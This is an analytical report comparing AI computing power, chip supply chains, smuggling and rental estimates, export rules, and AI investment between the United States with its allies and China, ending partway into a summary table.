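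The components of ChinaTalk's estimate also help explain why estimates of China's share differ so much. ChinaTalk puts the world total at 20 million H100-equivalents, citing Epoch AI. Legal imports and Huawei's chips make up about 6% of that, close to Epoch AI's figure by owner. Adding chips from other Chinese designers and smuggled chips brings the share to 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure by location. Including rented compute raises it to 14%. These three shares describe much the same stock of hardware, so an author who quotes the 5% and another who quotes the 14% may agree about the underlying chips.

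Even the largest of these shares is small compared with what leading American developers use. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using a little over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Together with OpenAI's 1.74 million, that roughly equals ChinaTalk's total for all of China.

### How much more could smugglers have moved?

Smuggling is one of the likelier sources of any large error in ChinaTalk's total. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch AI notes that its median is higher than those of ChinaTalk and CNAS but well within their ranges. The estimate covers only chips physically moved into China.

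Later evidence comes from Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, which compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found a much larger mismatch further up the supply chain. The servers China records as coming from Taiwan are worth 75 times those Taiwan reports shipping to China. This gap alone does not prove smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia produces the same mismatch even if no one broke the law. The prices are stronger evidence, since servers reaching China through Malaysia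 and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. The suspicious trade visible in public records totals at least $11 billion in 2026.

SemiAnalysis concludes from its own data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's Nvidia chips implies about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is three times ChinaTalk's figure for smuggling, though SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of another year. It would raise the compute inside China from 1.8 million H100-equivalents to about 2.8 million. The conversion assumes that the 1.5 gigawatts refers to computing equipment alone. If it includes cooling and other overheads, the number of chips is smaller.

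Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights, the internal values of a trained model, from several Chinese developers. Training starts from random numbers whose patterns depend on the hardware that generated them, and traces of these numbers survive in the weights. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Chinese companies may not buy. Earlier models from the same four companies matched the older Hopper generation. The match shows which hardware generated the starting values. The same hardware probably did the training too, but the match does not prove this, or show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad.

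### Renting chips abroad

Renting gave Chinese companies legal access to chips they could not legally import. In spring 2026 they could not buy Blackwell chips at all, and licences for Nvidia's older H200 reportedly allowed at most 75,000 chips per customer. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that no such cap applied to rentals, even of Blackwells.

Some of the rented chips are in countries allied to the United States. Carnegie India describes a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Each B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so those chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. Much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia will also serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it under contracts lasting five to seven years.

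Analysts disagree about how useful this compute is. Carnegie India reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk argues that delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese companies from using this compute for large training runs, but that seems doubtful, because chips mostly exchange data with others in the same data centre during training, so the distance to Beijing matters little. A better reason for discounting the total is that it is spread across many sites, which a developer could not easily combine for one large run.

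At least one Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, depends heavily on overseas compute. It normally releases a major model every six months, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects to take 12 months or more per model if it loses access to overseas compute entirely.

### What rental does to the ratio

In a December 2026 study for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Pilz and Khan put the American lead over China in computing power at 11 to 1 when counted by location and 8.1 to 1 when counted by user.

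Rental can produce a gap of that size. Suppose the United States hosts 22 million B300-equivalents and China hosts 2 million, round numbers chosen to give a ratio of 11 to 1, and Chinese companies rent another 670,000 abroad. Counted by user, China's total is then 2.67 million. If the rented chips are in third countries, the ratio falls to 22 ÷ 2.67, or 8.2 to 1. If they are in the United States, the American total also falls, to 21.33 million, and the ratio is 21.33 ÷ 2.67, or 8.0 to 1.

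The rented chips equal only 3% of the American stock but a third of the Chinese stock. Because the Chinese stock is so much smaller, missing a few hundred thousand chips in China or Malaysia would noticeably change the ratios between the two stocks, while missing a million in the United States would have little effect.

Pilz and Khan also compare the top five AI developers on each side, which leaves out chips that do other work, such as choosing advertisements. The American five have 10 times the computing power of the Chinese five, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18. That interval includes both national ratios, so it is unclear whether America's leading developers are further ahead than the country as a whole.

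The developers' lead shrinks to 6.2 to 1 when Pilz and Khan measure memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's weights. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed, but it reads 4 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the most common H100. China's 1.5 million H20s thus count as 224,000 H100s by speed and almost 1.8 million by bandwidth. Speed matters more for training a model, while bandwidth matters more for much of the work of serving it to users.

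| What the estimate counts | Source | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location, 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 5 to 1 |
| Compute acquired since 2022, by location | Epoch AI | 7 to 1 |
| Five American companies against all Chinese owners, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | about 13 to 1 |
| All compute, by location | Pilz and Khan | 11 to 1 |
| All compute, by user | Pilz and Khan | 8.1 to 1 |
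| Top five developers, by speed | Pilz and Khan | 10 to 1 |
| Top five developers, by memory bandwidth | Pilz and Khan | 6.2 to 1 |

The counts by location rise from 5 to 7 to 11, but each estimate uses a different method, which may explain part of the rise. Some of it is probably real, since the United States has been taking a growing share of new chips, and newer chips are faster.

### The American rule on remote access

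Until November 2026, American export controls applied to the chips themselves and mostly ignored who used them remotely. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had drawn attention to the practice. A new rule took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's export control bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

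According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a company to get a licence before exporting or transferring advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The requirement also applies to Macau and to other places under an American arms embargo. It covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot import chips for Japanese customers and then use them for Chinese ones without a licence.

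"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 300 B200s. Tencent's deal in Japan is about 50 times the threshold. The rule adds up the processing performance of data centres that are networked to work as one, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites.

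Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions." The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

The rule still leaves one large gap because Chinese companies can legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. Elsewhere, the rule already seems to be having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

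If the rule ended all overseas rental, ChinaTalk's total would fall by more than a third, to 1.8 million, and the ratio by user would rise to equal the ratio by location. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, estimates that strict enforcement against rental and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise the American lead in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. Rhodium counts American compute by location (what is installed in the United States) and Chinese compute by user (what is available to Chinese firms anywhere).

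### What the other allies host and own

No published estimate gives a total for America's allies, but existing figures suggest upper and lower limits. If the United States has 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 and China has 10%, all other countries together have 18%. That 18% includes allies such as Canada, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan, but also Malaysia, Singapore, India, the Gulf states and others. At the low end, the European Union alone had almost 5% of the clusters in the 2025 dataset.

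The other allies on the list therefore probably host between 5 and 18% of the world's AI compute. A working figure of 10% seems reasonable, though it is little more than an assumption that they have a little over half of the compute outside the United States and China. Adding it to the American share raises the ratio to China's share from 7.2:1 to 8.2:1. The low and high ends of the range would give 7.7:1 and 9:1.

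Allied companies and governments own less compute than their countries host, because American cloud companies own many of the data centres there. At the end of 2025, the five big American companies and China together held about 76% of the world's compute. The remaining 24% was split among allied owners, Gulf investors, smaller American companies such as CoreWeave, and everyone else.

Installations that allied companies and governments run themselves tend to be small. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists up to 10,000 B200s for Deutsche Telekom in Munich, and 4,000 for Naver and just over 1,000 for SK Telecom, both South Korean companies. SoftBank in Japan has about 4,000 B200s and 4,000 Hopper chips, and Taiwan's national computing centre has 1,760 H200s. Together these come to about 53,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 0.25% of the world total, though the index is incomplete. Tencent's one contract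 with a Japanese provider covers more than twice as much compute as SoftBank's two listed installations.

That contract also shows how the same chips can be counted twice. If the chips are in Japan, they belong in the allied total by location and in China's by user, and a careless comparison will include them in both. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the other allies host 3 million B300-equivalents, including all 670,000 rented chips. By location, the allies lead China by 25 million to 2 million, or 12.5 to 1. By user, they lead by 24.33 million to 2.67 million, or 9.1 to 1. Counting the rented chips on both sides gives 25 million to 2.67 million, or 9.4 to 1. Here the double counting changes the by-user ratio only slightly, but counting by user instead of location reduces the ratio by more than a quarter.

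## Shares of the chip supply chain

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Typically, an American company designs the chip, a Taiwanese company makes it with Dutch, American and Japanese machines, and a Korean company supplies the memory. Allies therefore matter much more to chip production than to the number of installed chips, where the United States leads even without counting theirs. The apparent size of each country's contribution depends on whether analysts count money, silicon or the number of alternative suppliers.

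### Shares of the value added

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a widely used CSET brief by Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), estimates that American firms contributed 39% of the value of the world's chip supply chain, firms from Japan, Europe, Taiwan and South Korea another 53%, and Chinese firms 6%. The data are mostly from 2019 and cover all chips, including those in cars and phones.

Khan and colleagues first estimated how much each segment of the chain adds to the total value, then what share of that segment each country's firms had. A country's total is a weighted average:

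value-added share = the sum, over all segments, of (segment's share of total value × country's share of that segment)

Fabrication, the making of circuits on silicon, added 38.4% of the supply chain's value. American firms had 33% of fabrication, which accounts for about 13 percentage points of America's 39% overall share.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published a later estimate in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024). It attributed 38% of the value added in 2022 to the United States, 12% each to Japan and South Korea, and 11% each to the EU, Taiwan and China. China's share seems to have nearly doubled in three years.

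Much of that rise comes from a change of method. Khan and colleagues assigned every segment by the location of a firm's headquarters, while Varadarajan and colleagues assigned fabrication and packaging by the location of the plant. A Korean-owned memory factory in China therefore counts as Korean in the first estimate and Chinese in the second. Fabrication and packaging account for more than half of China's 11%. Using the older, headquarters-based shares for these two segments in the newer calculation lowers China's total to about 7%. The United States and the four allied economies together are far ahead in both estimates, with 92% in the first and 84% in the second.

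### Following one chip

Nvidia's B300, the basis for the B300-equivalent, has two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) and eight stacks of HBM, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP) report *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The table covers the stages of making such a chip, from design to packaging. Most of the newer figures come from *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book on Taiwan's chip industry that uses data from the market research firm TrendForce. The others come from the CSET and SIA estimates.

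| Step | What the shares measure | United States | Main allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software and reusable designs | Company revenue, 2022 | 68% | Europe 25% | 3% or less |
| Chip design | Revenue of the ten largest design companies, 2025 | 92% | Taiwan 7% | 1% |
| Manufacturing tools | Revenue of the ten largest toolmakers, third quarter of 2025 | 44% | Netherlands 28%, Japan 24% | 4% |
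| Silicon wafers | Company revenue, 2019 | 0% | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16%, Europe 14%, South Korea 10% | 4% |
| Contract fabrication, all chips | Company revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 3% | Taiwan 78%, South Korea 7% | 8% |
| Fabrication of processors below 10 nanometres | Location of capacity, 2022 | about 0% | Taiwan 69%, South Korea 31% | about 0% |
| Memory design, all types | Value added, 2022 | 25% | South Korea 60%, Japan 7%, Taiwan 4% | 3% |
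| Outsourced packaging and testing | Revenue of the ten largest companies, 2024 | 15% | Taiwan 54%, South Korea 2% | 29% |

Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with specialised software. Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics had about 70% of the market for this software in 2021, according to CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. All three are based in the United States, but Mentor belongs to the German company Siemens, so the American share depends partly on whether Mentor is counted as American or German. Empyrean, the leading Chinese supplier, increased its revenue sixfold between 2018 and 2023, selling mostly within China.

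Nvidia took 57% of the revenue of the ten largest design companies in 2025. The 1% for China understates the country's share because the ranking leaves out HiSilicon, Huawei's design subsidiary, and most of China's more than 3,000 design companies. HiSilicon had $4.8 billion of revenue in 2024, according to another ranking in *Taiwan at the Core*. Across the whole design industry in 2024, American companies had about 69% of the market, Taiwanese companies 17% and Chinese companies 12%. India has an estimated 20% of the world's chip design engineers, but these figures hardly reflect their work because they count revenue by where companies are headquartered.

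A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, it deposits a film of material, prints a pattern on the film with light, and etches the pattern into it. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced chips require. American companies are strongest in machines for depositing, etching and inspecting. China's Naura had 4% of the revenue of the top ten equipment makers in the third quarter of 2025, though its sales had risen 42% in three months. Chinese factories still depend on foreign tools and are buying them quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, China took 30% of the world's new chipmaking equipment, more than any other market.

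Japan's main strength is in materials. Four Japanese companies sell about three-quarters of high-end photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern, and have a near-monopoly on the kind that works with EUV. Varadarajan and colleagues put Japan's share of materials at only 12% and Taiwan's at 28%, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that most of the leading suppliers are Japanese, American or European. Those figures may reflect where factories buy materials. The table therefore uses the older figures for silicon wafers, the discs on which factories make chips.

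TSMC makes the B300's processor dies. Its share of all contract fabrication reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), up from 60% in early 2023. Its position is even stronger in advanced chips, but published figures vary. An earlier SIA and BCG study, which Tom's Hardware covered in 2021, placed 92% of capacity below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and 8% in South Korea, compared with 69% and 31% in the 2024 report. TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona, so the American share of this capacity is no longer zero.

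SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only companies that supply HBM in quantity. Packaging, the last step, joins the memory and processor dies on a shared base. Capacity for TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, has been in short supply since 2023. Nvidia reserved much of it early, while Google and others ran short of parts. TrendForce expects the shortage to ease only slightly by 2027. The packaging shares in the table exclude work that TSMC does itself, so China's 29% overstates its role in packaging AI chips.

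### What shares of value and wafers miss

CSET estimates that fabrication tools add 14.9% of the chain's value and that European firms have 23% of that market, so European toolmakers, including ASML, contribute 3.4 percentage points. American design software contributes 1.4 points and Japanese wafers another 1.4. Together they contribute about 6 points, roughly as much as China does in total, but a country without these tools, software and wafers could not build a competitive AI chip industry.

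The calculation understates the importance of a chokepoint because it weights each step by what customers pay for it rather than by what they would lose without it. ASML's customers could not buy a substitute for an EUV machine even at ten times the price. Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule fits this case better than a weighted average.

Chokepoints also differ in how quickly their loss would affect chip supply, which market shares do not show. If ASML stopped shipping machines, TSMC could keep running the ones it has for as long as it could get parts and repairs, so the loss would first prevent expansion. If TSMC's factories stopped, the supply of new Nvidia chips would run out within months.

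Analysts usually measure a chip factory's capacity by how many wafers it can start in a month, which overstates the importance of older chips. By that measure, China had 24% of world capacity in 2022, the largest share of any country, and the United States had 10%. But for processors and other logic chips, China had 33% of capacity at 28 nanometres or older, 6% at 10 to 22 nanometres, and almost none below 10.

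In capacity figures, a wafer of simple controllers counts the same as a wafer of AI processors, although the AI wafer is worth many times more. Deloitte estimates that AI chips bring in roughly half of the industry's revenue but make up less than 0.2% of the chips sold. The average AI chip therefore sells for at least 500 times as much as the average of all other chips. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that wafer counts do not fully reflect investment in the most advanced factories, but their value-added estimate still uses capacity to divide fabrication among countries. This is another reason to treat China's 11% with caution.

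### How many AI chips each side produces

Computing power is a more useful measure of finished chips for AI. IFP forecast that American firms would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, up from 3.67 million in 2025. It put Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000, about 1 to 2% of the American total. Other Chinese companies together produce perhaps half as much as Huawei.

"American production" here means chips that American firms design. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and much of their memory is Korean. IFP's estimate that the "American advantage" in making HBM was more than 3,000 to 1 in 2025 also includes allied production, since two of the three suppliers are Korean. The forecast is better read as a forecast of output from an allied supply chain whose products carry American brands, and it depends on Taiwan remaining part of that chain.

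Huawei's output also contains allied parts. In every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip as of October 2025, the processor dies came from TSMC and the memory came from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled these parts before Washington tightened its export rules. IFP concluded that China might not yet have mass-produced Huawei's AI chips domestically.

The number of new chips each side gets depends on exports and smuggling as well as production. IFP assumes that three-quarters of American-designed chips stay in the United States, which gives the country 5.17 million B300-equivalents in 2026, and that China makes 167,000. Without exports to China or smuggling, the ratio is 31 to 1. If smugglers took 4% of American output, China would gain about 276,000 more, which is more than it produces itself, and the ratio would fall to between 11 and 12 to 1. The size of the American lead in new chips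 therefore depends more on enforcement against smuggling than on how many chips Huawei was expected to produce that year.

The ratio also depends on the number format used to measure chip speed. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives a no-smuggling ratio of 21 to 1 with 8-bit numbers and 49 to 1 with 4-bit numbers, which Huawei's chips do not support. Most AI training did not yet use 4-bit numbers when IFP made the estimate, so the lower ratio was the fairer one for training.

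*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares Huawei with Nvidia alone. It estimates that Huawei produced about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and would produce 4% as much in 2026. These estimates are deliberately generous to Huawei. They assume that it made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and would make 2 million in 2026. The paper's middle case assumes 400,000 Huawei chips in 2025, which is 9% of Nvidia's 4.5 million but under 3% of Nvidia's computing power, because each Huawei chip is much slower.

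Both IFP and McGuire argued against selling better American chips to China, and evidence that Huawei is weak supports their argument. But IFP's range for Huawei in 2025 draws on five separate outside estimates, and even McGuire's generous case leaves Huawei far behind. The main uncertainty is whether China makes 1% or 5% as much as the American-led chain. The difference matters a good deal to Chinese developers, but the American-led chain leads either way.

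### China's limits in processing and memory

Export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying EUV machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older deep ultraviolet machines instead, which need several exposures to print details that EUV can print in one. The extra steps raise costs and create more defects. McGuire describes SMIC as stuck at the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing, which Nvidia last used for its 2020 A100.

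The defects make China's shortage of factory capacity worse. IFP estimates that in 2025 the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processor dies. Reports put China's yield, the proportion of usable chips, at 5 to 20% for Huawei's Ascend series, compared with a likely 60 to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell. With yields of 12.5% and 60%, the gap in usable output is 60 ÷ 12.5, or 4.8, times larger:

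35 to 38 × 4.8 = about 170 to 180

The reported yields vary fourfold, so this ratio is only a rough guide. SMIC's lower investment also makes it hard for the company to catch up with TSMC. SMIC spent $7.3 billion on plant and equipment in 2025, compared with TSMC's $40.9 billion.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may limit Huawei's chip output more than the supply of processor dies does. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked HBM. Its leading Ascend chip, the 910C, uses two dies, so 1.5 million dies would have been enough for 750,000 chips. SemiAnalysis also forecast that SMIC would increase its production of Ascend dies 2.75-fold during 2026, but the extra dies would not increase chip output if HBM remained the limit.

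IFP expected China to make enough HBM in 2026 for 275,000 Huawei 910C chips, equivalent to 55,000 B300s. Even the lowest estimate of Huawei's output that year is higher, at 62,000 B300-equivalents. The output estimates therefore imply that Huawei still had foreign memory in stock, or that Chinese memory production would grow faster than IFP expected.

Huawei makes up for slower chips partly by connecting more of them. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 of the 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips. But CloudMatrix needs about 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's best Blackwell servers for the same computing speed. Huawei's software is also more prone to faults when many chips work together.

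Huawei has made progress since those forecasts, and in September 2026 it announced that it was bringing forward its new chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) lists among its advances memory developed in-house, which has been a tight constraint, though the company still trails Nvidia's best products. According to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, the training version of the Ascend 960 will arrive three quarters early, which moves it from the last quarter of 2027 to around the start of that year. Peddie also reports that Huawei admitted supply cannot keep up with demand.

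Huawei's Eric Xu has said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian news report. The claim rests on Huawei's own data. Outselling Nvidia in China is also easier because American rules keep its best chips out of that market.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Companies outside China were short of memory too. HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, so a factory that makes more of one has less capacity for the other. Strong demand for HBM had already helped raise SK Hynix's revenue by 37% in 2025, to $60.6 billion, according to *Taiwan at the Core*.

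The shortage strengthens the position of the memory makers, particularly the two Korean ones. It also makes allied customers compete with each other, since a stack of HBM that goes into an Nvidia chip cannot go into a Google one. IFP points out that the same applies to exports, because when factories are full, memory and processor capacity used for a weaker chip for China cannot be used for a stronger one elsewhere.

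One Chinese company that benefited from the memory shortage is SMIC. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on TrendForce's data, reports that the shortage raised demand and prices for the flash memory that contract manufacturers make. Computer makers were also buying chips early. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, to more than $3 billion. That gave it 5.4% of the contract fabrication market, close to Samsung's 5.9%, according to *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (Evertiq, 2026). This growth is weak evidence of progress in advanced processors because so much of it came from older products.

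### Steps where China leads

AI servers need older types of chips to regulate power, as well as processors, and TrendForce reports rising demand for these power chips. China has the world's largest capacity for older logic chips, and SIA and BCG expect its share to grow. Losing access to Chinese-made chips could therefore disrupt data centre construction, although buyers have many more alternatives to these chips than to EUV machines.

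China also leads narrowly in assembling, testing and packaging chips, with 30% of world capacity in 2022 compared with Taiwan's 28%. Chinese companies are gaining ground in the outsourced part of this work. In 2024 revenue rose 14% at the Chinese companies in the top ten and fell 1% at their Taiwanese competitors. Most of the work is conventional packaging, which depends more on low labour costs than on rare skills.

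China's position is strongest at the start of the chain. Varadarajan and colleagues report that China mines and refines the vast majority of the world's gallium, rare earths and many other critical minerals. Manufacturers use gallium in some power and radio chips, and rare earths in polishing compounds and the magnets of precision motors. China has required licences for gallium exports since 2023, so it can delay or refuse shipments, much as the United States and its allies restrict chipmaking tools.

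The value-added estimates largely omit this dependence because the minerals cost so little compared with a finished chip. The CSET brief's definition of a chokepoint excludes it entirely, since a chokepoint there must be an item that China lacks and only the United States and its allies produce. Under a broader definition that includes any step with too few suppliers, refined gallium is a Chinese chokepoint.

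China's control of mineral refining probably gives it less leverage than the allied countries get from EUV lithography. Refining uses well-known chemistry, companies can recover some minerals from old devices, and a government willing to pay more could finance plants elsewhere. Those plants would still take years to build, and stockpiles would have to last until they opened. China would find it harder to replace ASML, whose machines no other company has matched commercially, but the allied countries do not control the entire supply chain.

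## Capital and electricity

Buying chips takes money, and running them takes electricity. The United States has far more money invested in AI than China, even without its allies. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and about as much as the United States and its allies combined.

### Private investment in AI companies

The gap is widest in venture capital and other private funding. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. European companies, including British ones, received $20.9 billion, and those in Canada, Australia, South Korea and Japan received another $9.7 billion. Together, these allies attracted about $31 billion, two and a half times as much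 as China but about a tenth as much as the United States. Including them raises the ratio to about 25.5 to 1.

The figures come from Quid, a data company, and cover AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. A few deals dominate the totals. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, more than AI companies in all the other allied countries combined received that year. The figures classify investment by where the company is based, so Japanese money invested in an American company counts as American.

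The gap of 23 to 1 is also very recent. The growth rates in the same survey imply a ratio of about 12 to 1 in 2024, and the ratio for 2013 to 2024 as a whole was about 4 to 1.

### Chinese state money

Quid's data leave out most of what the Chinese state invests. Much of that money passes through government guidance funds, which officials set up to earn a return while steering money into industries the government favours. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies.

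From 2013 to 2025, private investors put $757 billion into American AI companies and $132 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. Including government guidance funds raises China's total to $316 billion. Stanford HAI reports that the American government also spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, which brings the American total to $778 billion and the ratio to 2.5 to 1. The second ratio is rough because the periods do not match and some deals may be counted under both private investment and guidance funds in China's total.

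The figure for 2025 alone is harder to correct. If the guidance funds had invested their whole $184 billion in the ten years to 2023, they would have averaged about $18 billion a year. Adding that much to China's private total for 2025 would cut the ratio from 23 to about 9. In March 2025 China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, but that is the fund's planned size, not money it has already spent.

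The Chinese state has put a similar amount into chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report more than $150 billion of support since 2014, plus a further package in 2024 worth up to $47.5 billion. Amazon alone plans to spend more than the two combined in 2026. Spending on chip plants is the fairer comparison, though. The $150 billion is large for a public subsidy, but over about 12 years it averages some $12.5 billion a year, less than a third of what TSMC, an allied company, invested out of its own business in 2025.

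### What companies spend on data centres

Most of the money for data centres comes from large companies' profits and borrowing, which the investment figures above omit. The biggest American technology companies were expected to spend about $640 billion to $670 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026, according to estimates made in the first half of that year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use the higher figure, which is about 2% of American GDP.

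The companies have since raised their plans. By late October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a combined $720 to 740 billion and had already spent more than $515 billion of it, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and puts the total at up to $828 billion. These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. They also cover data centres abroad, so they measure American companies' spending worldwide rather than what they build in the United States.

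Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that China's spending on AI infrastructure will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan, or $139 billion. It compares this with American data centre investment of about $800 billion, which is 5.8 times as much.

Quarterly accounts show a similar result. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four American companies spent about $172 billion that quarter, 8.6 times as much. This comparison leaves out TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which publishes no accounts. 虎嗅网, a Chinese business news site, guesses in *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) that ByteDance spends at least about as much as Tencent, whose capital spending was 52.8 billion yuan that quarter. Adding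 $8 billion for ByteDance lowers the ratio to about 6 to 1.

Higher prices account for part of the growth in Chinese spending. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% in a year, which the company attributed partly to higher component prices. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, likewise links ByteDance's larger budget partly to the rising cost of memory. American companies face the same component shortage, so higher prices inflate their spending totals too.

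Both groups are also running short of cash. Free cash flow is what a company has left from its operations after capital spending. Rhodium Group finds that the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and that of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan to minus 16 billion. The five American companies covered the gap mainly with long-term bonds, raising a net $163 billion of debt in six months. The Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and selling shares, so they are exposed if the stock market falls. Weak consumer spending is also hurting their other businesses, such as online shopping and advertising.

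American companies are vulnerable to investors' worries too. On 30 October, concern about AI spending helped reduce the combined value of the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index by more than $1 trillion, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

### Adjusting for Chinese prices

Comparing spending in dollars understates what China gets for its money. Goldman Sachs, quoted by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, expected five American companies to spend more than $750 billion in 2026 and four Chinese ones about $100 billion. Yet by the middle of 2025 China's data centre capacity was already 60% of America's. Goldman Sachs attributes this to lower construction costs and to state spending that does not appear in the companies' accounts. The government plans to put 2 trillion yuan into computing networks between 2026 and 2030, or about $60 billion a year.

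The usual way to correct for price differences is purchasing power parity, which values the same goods and services equally in both countries. The International Monetary Fund estimates that China's GDP is about 2.1 times as large on this basis as at market exchange rates. Multiplying all of China's $139 billion by 2.1 would give $292 billion and reduce the American lead to 2.7 to 1.

That correction is too large, however, because it assumes that everything in a data centre is cheaper in China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that computing equipment makes up the large majority of the cost and sells for similar prices worldwide. If 30% of the money goes on land, labour, buildings and other things with local prices, only that part needs adjusting:

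139 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 2.1) = about $185 billion

The ratio then falls from 5.8 to 4.3. The 30% is an assumption, but any plausible figure leaves the United States well ahead.

| | United States ($ billion) | China ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | 286 | 12 | 23 to 1 |
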